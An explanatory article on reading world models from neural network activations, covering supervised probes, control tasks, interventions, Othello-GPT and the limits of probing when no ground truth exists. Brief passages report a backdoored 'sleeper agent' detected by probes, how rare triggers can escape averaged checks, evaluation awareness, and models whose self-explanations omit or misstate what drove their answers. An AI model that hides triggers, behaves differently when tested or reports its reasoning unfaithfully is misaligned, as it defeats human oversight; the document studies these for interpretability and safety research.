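# Decoding AI world models when researchers choose the variables and no ground truth exists

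## How researchers read a world model from a network's activations

Decoding a world model means using the numbers a neural network computes internally to work out what it represents about its surroundings. The network may play a video game, steer a robot or answer questions in English. It passes its input through a stack of processing stages, called layers, to produce an output. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and in a language model it does so at every position in the text. The list computed for a given input is called an activation. Researchers who run the network on their own machines can record any activation exactly, and can also overwrite it and let the rest of the computation continue.

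A state variable is a quantity that describes part of the environment's condition, such as the square a chess piece stands on or the speed of a cart. Its ground truth is its actual value, which someone knows independently of the network and of the method for reading the network. A world model is internal structure that represents the state of an environment and how that state changes, and that the network uses to predict or to act. (Engineers also give the name to a whole network that they train to simulate an environment. Such a simulator may or may not contain a world model in the internal sense.)

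Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, made the internal sense precise with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Let w be the state of a living room. A camera turns w into an image α(w), the earlier layers turn the image into an activation f₁(α(w)), and the later layers turn the activation into motor commands. Now take a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it, and write φ(w) for the plan that matches the room. The activations contain this simplified picture of the room if some simple function g recovers it from them:

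g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The definition requires g to be simple because, if g could be any function, its output could always be called a model of the room, and every network would qualify. Li and colleagues covered only the current state and left the effects of actions to later work, so a reading that meets their definition is evidence for the part of a world model that represents the present, but not yet for the part that predicts change.

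### Why researchers do not simply ask the model

A language model's description of its own reasoning can be wrong, although reading it takes far less work than reading activations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. The model, however, described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In other experiments, researchers slipped an answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though critics cited in the same paper caution that hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are.

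*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives a structural reason for gaps between a model's explanation and the computation behind its answer. The model produces the explanation in a further run of the network, which starts from the answer already given, and nothing guarantees that this run involves whatever determined that answer.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compared models' self-reports with their activations. He altered the internal computation of eight openly available models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones no better than chance. Simple classifiers that he trained on the activations of two of these models detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. This evidence comes from one preprint and covers only small models (up to 15 billion parameters) and an artificial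 kind of event. Self-reports can still carry some information after fine-tuning. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report the alterations did so almost perfectly, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes fine-tuned models whose statements about how heavily they weighed various attributes in a choice correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that actually drove the choice. It remains unclear whether these models observed their own decision process or recalled a stored fact about themselves.

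A report can also be incomplete or insincere. Ferrara cites work on DeepSeek-R1 in which the reasoning text contained politically sensitive material that the final answer systematically left out. Readers could detect that omission from the reasoning, but they couldn't detect it from a transcript if a model kept such material out of its text altogether.

### The supervised probe

The usual instrument for reading activations is the supervised probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts labels from a frozen network's activations. "Frozen" means that the researcher stops all further training of the network, so that the probe can measure it without changing it. The researcher runs the network on many inputs and stores, for each, the activation h at a chosen layer together with a label y, the value of the state variable for that input. An optimiser then adjusts a matrix W and a vector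 b on one part of these pairs until

y ≈ softmax(Wh + b)

holds as closely as possible. Here Wh + b gives one score per possible value of the variable, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The researcher tests the result on the held-out pairs, which the optimiser never saw. For a variable that is a number, such as a position, the probe drops the softmax and predicts Wh + b itself.

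Suppose the vacuum cleaner's network has a layer with only two numbers, and the variable is whether the door is open. Three activations recorded with the door open are (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4), and three recorded with it closed are (0, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5). No cut-off on either number alone separates the two groups, but the first number minus the second is +1 whenever the door is open and −1 whenever it is closed. A probe can therefore use the weights (1, −1) for "open" and (−1, 1) for "closed", with b set to zero. For the activation (3, 2), the scores are 1 for "open" and −1 for "closed", which softmax converts to an 88% probability that the door is open.

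Suppose four held-out activations have differences of 3 and −0.5 with the door open, and −1 and −2 with it closed. Accuracy is the share of cases the probe classifies correctly, which is three out of four here because it labels the −0.5 case as closed. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It is 1 here, the maximum, because both open cases score higher than both closed ones, and the probe's only error came from a misplaced cut-off. Chance level is 0.5. For numerical variables, the measure is R², the share of the variable's variation that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

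The labels can come from a simulator, from people or from another model. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong, and read the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. People supply labels when, for example, they mark reviews as positive or negative. In LatentQA, a method in which a language model learns to answer questions about activations, an off-the-shelf model writes both the prompts that produce the activations and the questions and answers that serve as labels.

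With a language model, researchers can also use a contrast pair, which takes less work. They complete the same question once with "yes" and once with "no", then compare the two activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. Researchers asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, completed the question both ways, and subtracted the average "no" activation from the average "yes" activation. Projecting new activations onto the resulting direction picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. But the researchers attributed this result to the triggered activations lying so far from the others that many directions would have separated them.

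All the probes so far are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds one or more hidden layers and can find variables that a weighted sum misses. In one late layer of Zhang's Breakout simulator DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27, while an MLP had 0.91. But a nonlinear probe may compute the variable itself rather than read it from the activation. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, compare this to what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". Everything a person recognises by sight can in principle be decoded from the retina, because later stages can only lose information, but nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects. Most researchers therefore start with a linear probe, reasoning that the next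 layer can probably extract whatever a weighted sum can. As Ivanova and colleagues point out, this is only a rough proxy for what the next layer can extract, because most steps between layers are nonlinear.

### Two checks on a probe

A high score can mean that the activation holds the variable in accessible form, or that the probe is flexible enough to learn almost anything. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to distinguish between these explanations when probing an early language model, ELMo, for parts of speech. They gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while an MLP scored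 97.3% and 92.8%. The MLP's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags means little given how much better it memorised the random ones. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged this measure, finding that a probe that other evidence marked as most selective looked least selective on a control task. It also questioned whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Researchers still use control tasks, and they now design them around the shortcut they are worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states along a reasoning chain succeed when researchers patch them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score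 well by reading off position alone. To account for this, researchers compared the probes with controls that had labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average.

Even a selective probe shows only that a variable is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from activations. The network uses the variable if changing its representation changes the output accordingly. A variable can be decodable but unused, for instance when one part of an activation encodes it and the later layers use only the other part. The second check is therefore an intervention, in which researchers edit the variable's representation and observe the output.

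The vacuum cleaner shows how. The probe's direction is w = (1, −1). One kind of intervention, amnesic probing, deletes whatever lies along that direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For the open-door activation (3, 2), the product h·w is 1 and ‖w‖² is 2, so h′ is (2.5, 2.5). The closed-door activation (2, 3) also becomes (2.5, 2.5), so any later computation that reads this activation gets the same input in both cases. If the robot then steers worse, it was using the information. If it steers as before, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Activation patching goes further by replacing the open-door component with the closed-door one, which turns (3, 2) into (2, 3). A robot that uses the variable should then behave as though the door were closed.

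When researchers edit a network's activations, the direction of the change in its output matters as much as the size. Li and colleagues cite a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and contained a single neuron that tracked sentiment. Holding the neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made it write positive text. An intervention should produce this kind of result, and Zhang's is weaker. He pushed the activations of his other simulator, IRIS, along the probe's direction and found that its predictions changed more the harder he pushed, with correlations of at least 0.96. But a large enough push in almost any direction would disturb the predictions, so the test does not show that the simulated ball moved to where the edit was meant to put it.

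Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple function cannot read it directly from the input. Zhang's baselines can be used to check this. A linear probe on the activations of IRIS recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85, while the same probe on the raw pixels scored −1.31, so the ball's position meets the criterion. For the paddle's position, the scores were 0.9994 and 0.9989. The paddle result is much weaker evidence of learning despite its higher score, because a linear probe could read the position almost as accurately from the pixels.

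### From brain scans to safety monitors

In the early 2000s, neuroscientists trained classifiers of this sort on brain activity to tell from a scan what a person was seeing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one measurement point in a functional MRI scan typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a researcher can read each number in an artificial network separately. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the method its name and its standard formula in work on image recognition. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The deeper layers put the information in the photograph into a form that a weighted sum can use,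 without adding to it.

Researchers now probe language models to check whether a statement is true, whether the model is about to make an error, and whether it is hallucinating. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reviews these uses and newer ones in models that call external tools. Researchers also use probe directions to steer models, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes. In their survey, Barez and colleagues accept probes alone for establishing that information is present, comparing layers, and suggesting hypotheses that interventions can then test. They reject them as evidence that a model uses a variable, or that a variable is absent because a probe failed to find it.

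Alain and Bengio summed up probing as a question: "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?" The researcher has to choose the factor, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) places probes among the methods that start with a concept the researcher proposes and then look for the parts of the network that match it. No probe tests for a state variable that nobody has proposed, even if the network relies on it heavily.

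Researchers must also know the variable's value for every example used to train or test the probe. For an Atari game, they can read those values from the game's memory. When a network can work out something that no person or instrument can confirm, researchers can't label the examples or check the probe's answers.

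## Why a supervised probe finds only the variables its labels name

The optimiser that trains a supervised probe chooses the W and b that minimise the total error on the activations hᵢ against their labels yᵢ:

Σᵢ loss(softmax(Whᵢ + b), yᵢ)

A supervised probe is trained only to predict its labels, which exist only if somebody has defined a variable and measured it on every input. So researchers can't learn anything from the probe or its score about a variable that is statistically unrelated to those labels, even if the network relies on that variable constantly.

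The vacuum cleaner's six activations are (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4) with the door open, and (0, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5) with it closed. The sum of the two numbers is 1, 5 or 9 in both groups, so it doesn't depend on the door. Suppose it tracks the robot's distance from its charging dock. The door probe, with weights (1, −1), is right every time, and it would be just as accurate if the sum were random noise. A researcher who labeled only the door's state would get a perfect score without learning that the network represents distance.

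In their review of open problems, Sharkey and colleagues write that probing "can only identify concepts that we were already looking for". They add that the researcher must define the concept precisely enough to build good data for it, which can take substantial work for a single concept.

### Longer lists, failed probes and leftover activity

Sharkey and colleagues suggest loosening this limit by having language models produce the labels. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They wrote a definition of each concept and gave it to two copies of GPT-4o, one to write short passages that showed the concept and the other to write passages that lacked it. Both copies imitated sentence structures from old books so that a probe could not tell the two kinds of passage apart by their grammar. The researchers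 then had the model relabel every passage, using a prompt they revised until its labels agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time on at least 360 passages. This gave them between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept, which anyone can reuse to train probes on other models.

The pipeline reduces the work of building each new probe, but people still chose the concepts (somewhat arbitrarily, as Abdelwahab and colleagues say), defined them, and set the standard for a correct label. A language model could propose the concepts as well. It would draw them from a vocabulary learned largely from human writing, and it could label only what it can recognise in the input. Its list could run to many thousands of concepts and still omit a variable that no one has a word for. The model might coin a useful new concept, so automatic labelling could uncover some unnamed variables, but it would not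 guarantee that the list is complete.

Another objection is that a failed probe can be a clue to what a network is missing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained networks to predict the motion of a simulated cart with a pole attached. Two of these networks received only one image at a time, and the errors of their velocity probes were about 130% of those of a control trained on shuffled values. This failure made sense because a still image does not show motion. When the researchers supplied the true velocities as an extra input, the error fell to between 1% and 2%, and the networks' predictions improved.

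Here the failed probe correctly pointed to missing information. But the researchers tested for velocity because they already knew from physics that it matters, and they got its values from a simulator. A failure is also ambiguous. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) points out that a linear probe can fail because the network has not learned the concept or because it encodes the concept nonlinearly. Zhang's linear probe for the ball in Breakout failed for the second reason, since an MLP found the ball's position in the same layer. In both cases the failure concerns the variable the researcher named and gives little indication of what else the network represents.

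The best objection is that researchers can measure how much their probes leave out without naming it. The simplest measure is the share of the activations' variation that lies outside the probed directions. For the vacuum cleaner, the door direction accounts for 9% of the variation and the sum accounts for the other 91%. That doesn't show whether the network uses the sum, so the next step is to delete everything except the probed direction and see how well the robot still works. With w = (1, −1) and h̄ as the average activation, here (2.5, 2.5), the edit is

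h′ = h̄ + ((h − h̄)·w / ‖w‖²) w

Every open-door activation becomes (3, 2) and every closed-door one becomes (2, 3), so the edit keeps the information about the door and removes the distance from the dock. Suppose the robot normally finishes 90% of its rounds, 40% after this edit, and 20% when the researcher replaces every activation with the average. The door then accounts for (40 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 29%, of the performance that depends on this layer. The remaining 71% depends on something that nobody has probed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that researchers have developed metrics for the completeness of a set of concepts, but do not apply these metrics themselves.

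This measurement gets around part of the limit because it can reveal that something is missing. However, some of the lost performance may come from the edited activations being unlike any that the later layers received in training. Averaging also hides rare events. If a variable affects one run in a thousand, deleting it can lower the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the trigger of a sleeper agent could be such a variable. Researchers also can't tell from a figure of 71% what the missing variables are. To identify them, they need methods that discover structure without labels.

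The measurement also assumes that each probed direction carries only the variable it is named after, and often it doesn't.

### Finding a variable that the model lacks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the vacuum cleaner's network represents whether anyone is home, but the network tracks only whether the lights are on. In 900 of 1,000 recordings, either somebody is home with the lights on or nobody is home and the lights are off. When the probe is trained on labels for whether anyone is home, the optimiser finds the direction that encodes the lights, because nothing else in the activation predicts those labels as well, and the probe scores 90%. In cases like this, the probe's accuracy equals the rate at which the labels agree with the variable the network tracks.

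The usual checks do not catch this mistake. The probe also scores about 90% on held-out recordings from the same house. Random labels would be much harder to fit, so the probe looks selective. If the robot runs quietly whenever the lights are on, an intervention along the probe's direction will make it run quietly, and the researcher may conclude that it avoids disturbing people. The 100 recordings in which the lights are on in an empty house or off in an occupied one would expose the error, because the probe gets all of them wrong. But the researcher can pick out those recordings only after thinking of the lights, and probing cannot supply a variable that nobody has considered.

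Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how common such stand-ins can be in the image classifier ResNet-50. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. They then trained a second set of probes on false alarms. For horses, for example, they collected 50 photographs without horses that the first probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to tell these from other photographs without horses. On photographs with and without the real object, the ordinary probes averaged 81% and the ones trained on false alarms averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

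The two probes for the same object also pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in the same rooms. Some of the false alarms may have shown animals that resemble horses, in which case part of the 74% reflects the animal's shape rather than its surroundings. The training sets were also small for such a large network. Even so, a researcher who saw only the 81% could not tell how much of it came from the object.

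One might hope that a probe uses stand-ins only when it has nothing better to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this is not so. Even if the activation contains the concept in a form that allows 100% accuracy, training can put weight on something else. Take four activations in which the sign of the first number always gives the concept:

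| Activation | Concept | Distance to the boundary, first number only | Distance to the boundary, both numbers equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | present | 1 | 1.41 |
| (3, −1) | present | 3 | 1.41 |
| (−1, −1) | absent | 1 | 1.41 |
| (−3, 1) | absent | 3 | 1.41 |

The sign of the second number matches the concept in only two of the four cases, which is no better than chance. But those two cases are the closest to the boundary when the probe uses only the first number. A common training method, maximum margin, places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, so it gives both numbers equal weight. Standard logistic regression approaches the same solution if it is trained for long enough on perfectly separable data. The resulting probe would wrongly label a new activation (1, −2) "absent", because 1 − 2 is negative.

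This error also undermines amnesic probing, the deletion test from the previous section. If a network uses only the second number, deleting the probe's direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and removes the information the network uses. Its performance drops, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network was using the concept. Kumar and colleagues tested repeated deletion on four tasks: natural language inference (judging, for example, whether one sentence contradicts another), sentiment analysis, detecting mentions in tweets, and a synthetic task. The more strongly the concept correlated with the network's task, the more task information the deletion destroyed, until the network was only guessing.

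### The wording of the examples

After choosing a concept, researchers still need examples of it, and the result can depend more on how those examples are worded than on the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this for "evaluation awareness", a language model's ability to register that someone is testing it. To look for this ability, researchers take the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and its average activations on prompts that read like ordinary use. They then measure how well the resulting direction separates new prompts of the two kinds.

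Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and wrapped all 36 combinations around identical task text. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, one combination gave scores that rose with model size (correlation +0.94). Another, with the same test announcement but a different suggestion of ordinary use, gave scores that fell with size (correlation −0.82). Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with size, and Noël's range includes both results. Four models are few for a correlation, but two other series of models also produced trends in both directions.

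The directions changed with the wording. Two directions built from the same wording and different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings averaged 0.37. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. On a scale where 1 means the scores rank the models consistently, the usual design with one wording reached 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

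This study also had a stand-in variable, format, because the test items were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. Directions with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of each published score. Noël concludes only that a score from one wording cannot support comparisons between models, not that models fail to represent being tested. The study used differences between averages. Trained classifiers might be more or less sensitive, but they also depend on how their examples are worded.

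### Decoders that can confirm any hypothesis

Researchers often use interventions to rule out errors of this kind. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions can also mislead if the decoder is flexible enough. The paper examined causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob met for lunch, and Bob gave the book to", where the right answer is Ann. The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

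To test the algorithm, the researcher runs the network on two sentences, a base and a source. The part of the activation that supposedly encodes the variable goes from the source run into the base run. If the network then gives the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap, the test counts as a match, and the share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. Since the variable may be spread across many numbers, the researcher first rewrites the activation in new coordinates with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. The full operation is

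h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_base), φ(h_source)))

An optimiser adjusts φ to maximise the number of matches. The algorithm therefore serves the same purpose as labels in ordinary probing, and the researcher has to supply it.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ may be any invertible function, some φ gives a perfect match between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
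- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be grouped to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second assumption, that each input produces a distinct activation. This lets φ act as an enormous lookup table that maps each swapped combination to an activation that gives the required output. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting the second and third assumptions, though they acknowledge settings where one of them fails.

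"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" describes experiments on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear alignment maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model. The dilemma is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, while one who allows any map can confirm a false hypothesis.

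By the theorem, a perfect map exists, but finding one from limited data is harder. The learned map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from the training sentences, so a researcher needs test cases that differ from the training data in some important way. Linear maps may be enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences.

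But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that linear maps have a similar problem. The paper describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but connects to nothing downstream. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". If we write the two values as a pair, with −3 for "man" or 3 for "woman" followed by −1 for "is" or 1 for "are", then "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1).

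Suppose an alignment map treats the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a single variable. Swapping this component from the second sentence into the first changes (−3, −1) into (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model continues with "are". The model never uses gender to choose a verb, but the swap makes it look as though it does, because the map links the two. The researchers found such links in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a real feature must pass the intervention test, but that passing is not enough to show that a feature is real.

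### Correct states and wrong predictions

Even a probe that reads the right variable perfectly can miss a fault in the world model, because its labels describe the state at one moment and a world model must also represent how the state changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider made this second requirement precise. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when an agent takes action a in state s, and let r(s) be the network's activation for state s. The network also has a learned rule f̂ that predicts the next activation from the current one and the action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model, meaning one that makes its predictions in activations instead of images, faithful if

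f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every s and a

and if r gives every state a different activation. The equation says that predicting the next activation must give the same result as letting the world change and then encoding the new state. Suppose a cart is at position 3, the network stores positions doubled, and an action moves the cart to 4. A faithful network must turn 6 into 8. If it turns 6 into 7, its prediction is wrong, but a probe that halves the current activation still reads the current position correctly.

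They introduced latent rollout consistency (LRC) to measure the first condition. They encode the start of an episode, give the network the recorded actions, and let it predict H steps ahead from its own predictions. LRC(H) is the R² between the predicted activation and the one the network computes from what actually happened by step H. A faithful network scores 100% for every H. LRC needs no labels, so it can detect errors in variables that nobody has named, but it does not show which variables are wrong. A network whose activations barely reflect the world could also score well, because those activations could be easy to predict, so the researchers also used probes to check that the activations contained the state.

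They first separated the two measures in a case they controlled completely. A planner had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, in the standard CartPole task. It predicted the results of its actions with the real simulator instead of a learned network, and the true state served as the activation, so a probe scored a perfect R² of 1. When the researchers added noise to the simulated transitions, the probe's score stayed at 1, while both LRC and the planner's reward fell. In another version, they kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoding. LRC collapsed, but probes still did well and the reward could remain high. A low LRC alone therefore does not show that the network has learned the wrong rules of motion.

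The main experiments covered three families of world models. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to earn reward. TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing anything. LeWM learns only to predict its own next activation, and a separate planner uses it to choose actions. The researchers trained each on CartPole, Pendulum (swinging up a pendulum) and Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm to a target), once from the simulator's exact state and once from images. They trained MLP probes on the frozen networks and expressed each error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled values. Position errors were between 0% and 7% in most conditions. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22%, and were much higher for networks trained on images.

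On CartPole, the researchers also trained versions that received images together with the true velocities. Low probe errors did not guarantee good predictions in these versions:

| Model and input | Velocity error | LRC at 10 steps | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, exact state | 1.18% | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus velocities | 1.81% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
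| LeWM, exact state | 0.73% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image plus velocities | 1.28% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

A probe could read the velocities accurately in all four. Yet TD-MPC2, when given an image and velocities, could barely predict its own activations 30 steps ahead, and it earned nearly as much reward as the version given the exact state. LeWM predicted its activations well from the same input but earned little reward. LeWM's separate planner may explain part of that gap. The researchers also note that swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps.

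LeWM could also fail the task completely even when probe errors were small. The researchers passed CartPole's exact state through up to three layers of invertible nonlinear functions before giving it to LeWM. This made the state harder to read without removing information. With one layer, the position error was about 0.5% and LeWM solved the task. With two layers, the error was just over 1.5% and LeWM failed. The version trained on ordinary images had an error slightly above 1% and also failed. Velocity errors probably contributed to the failures, so these figures do not establish a position error above which LeWM fails.

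According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. That claim fits the networks trained on images better than LeWM with the exact state, which had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and a reward of 757. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider are more cautious in their discussion. They studied only simple environments without randomness, and present the failures as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model. For TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, they suggest that the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate future reward may hold predictive information of their own. If so, probes for positions and velocities in the encoded state could miss that information, because it may be elsewhere and in a form nobody has labelled.

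## How a model's variables can differ from the researcher's

A network that predicts its environment well must store information about it, but training doesn't require it to store the variables a researcher would choose. An ontology is the set of variables a person or model uses to describe the world. When a model's ontology differs from the researcher's, a probe can miss a variable that the model tracks almost perfectly, or underestimate a model that has inferred everything its inputs allow.

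To define the possible relations between the researcher's variable and the model's, let s be the complete situation, meaning the state of the environment and everything the model has observed so far. Let φ(s) be the researcher's variable, m(s) the model's variable, and c(s) the context that both the researcher and the model have, such as whose turn it is in a game. In the table below, φ "fixes" m if any two situations with the same value of φ also have the same value of m.

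| Relation | Definition | Example from the vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding | Given c, φ fixes m and m fixes φ | The researcher records whether the dock is north or south of the robot, and the network whether it is ahead or behind. The context is the robot's heading. |
| Coarser grouping | φ fixes m, but m does not fix φ | The researcher records the exact position, and the network only the room. |
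| Distribution over states | m gives the probability of each value of φ, given the observations so far | The researcher records whether a door is open, and the network holds an 80% probability that it is. |
| No counterpart | Nothing on the researcher's list fixes m, even together with c and the probabilities of the listed variables | The network tracks something that varies while everything on the list stays the same. |

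### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-studied recoding comes from the board game Othello. Black and white take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of moves and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers removed all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games could not explain the result.

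They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then counted the legal moves on the edited board that the model missed and the illegal ones it predicted. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. They concluded that the model uses a representation of the board and that this representation "appears to be nonlinear in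 an essential way".

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later confirmed that the model uses the board but overturned the claim that it represents the board nonlinearly. They probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. A linear probe for mine, yours or empty classified about 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, while linear probes for black, white or empty reached only about 75%.

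A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let M be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let P be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour C, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is the product of the two:

| M (owner) | P (player to move) | C = M × P | M + P − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (black) | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 (white) | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 (white) | −1 |
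| −1 | −1 | 1 (black) | −3 |

Suppose the four cases are equally frequent and a linear probe predicts C as aM + bP + d. Its average squared error is 1 + a² + b² + d², because M, P and C each average zero and no two are correlated. The error is smallest when a, b and d are zero, so the best linear probe predicts 0 for every activation.

A probe can do better if only the sign of its output has to be right. The rule "black if M + P − 1 is positive" gets three of the four cases right, as the last column shows. No linear rule gets all four. It would need positive scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative scores for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but each pair of scores adds up to 2d, where d is the rule's constant term, and 2d can't be both positive and negative. If the researcher knows whose turn it is, a linear rule works, because C equals M on black's turns and −M on white's.

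The 75% in the Othello experiment arises differently from the three out of four here. The board fills from 4 discs to 64 over a game, so about half the squares are empty on average. A linear probe can recognise these, because a square outside the centre is empty exactly when it does not appear in the list of moves. If the probe then guessed the colour of every disc, it would score about 75%. The linear black/white probes may therefore have learned little about colour.

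In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda describes how he found the better variable in about 20 hours. He suspected that the network stored simpler features as directions and that the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from them. He compared two games that differed only in the last move, which changed whether the square C0 was a legal next move. He then copied the values of individual neurons from the model's run on one game into its run on the other. Copying a single neuron in layer 5 restored 75% of the difference in the model's score for C0.

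Nanda looked at the positions in which this neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a single game, the neuron was active on every other move. When he swapped the colours on alternate moves, the two patterns became the same one, with an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2. If C0 is empty, the player may move there, because the new disc traps the one on D1. He trained separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns, and both were almost perfect. Their directions were nearly opposite, as C = M × P predicts.

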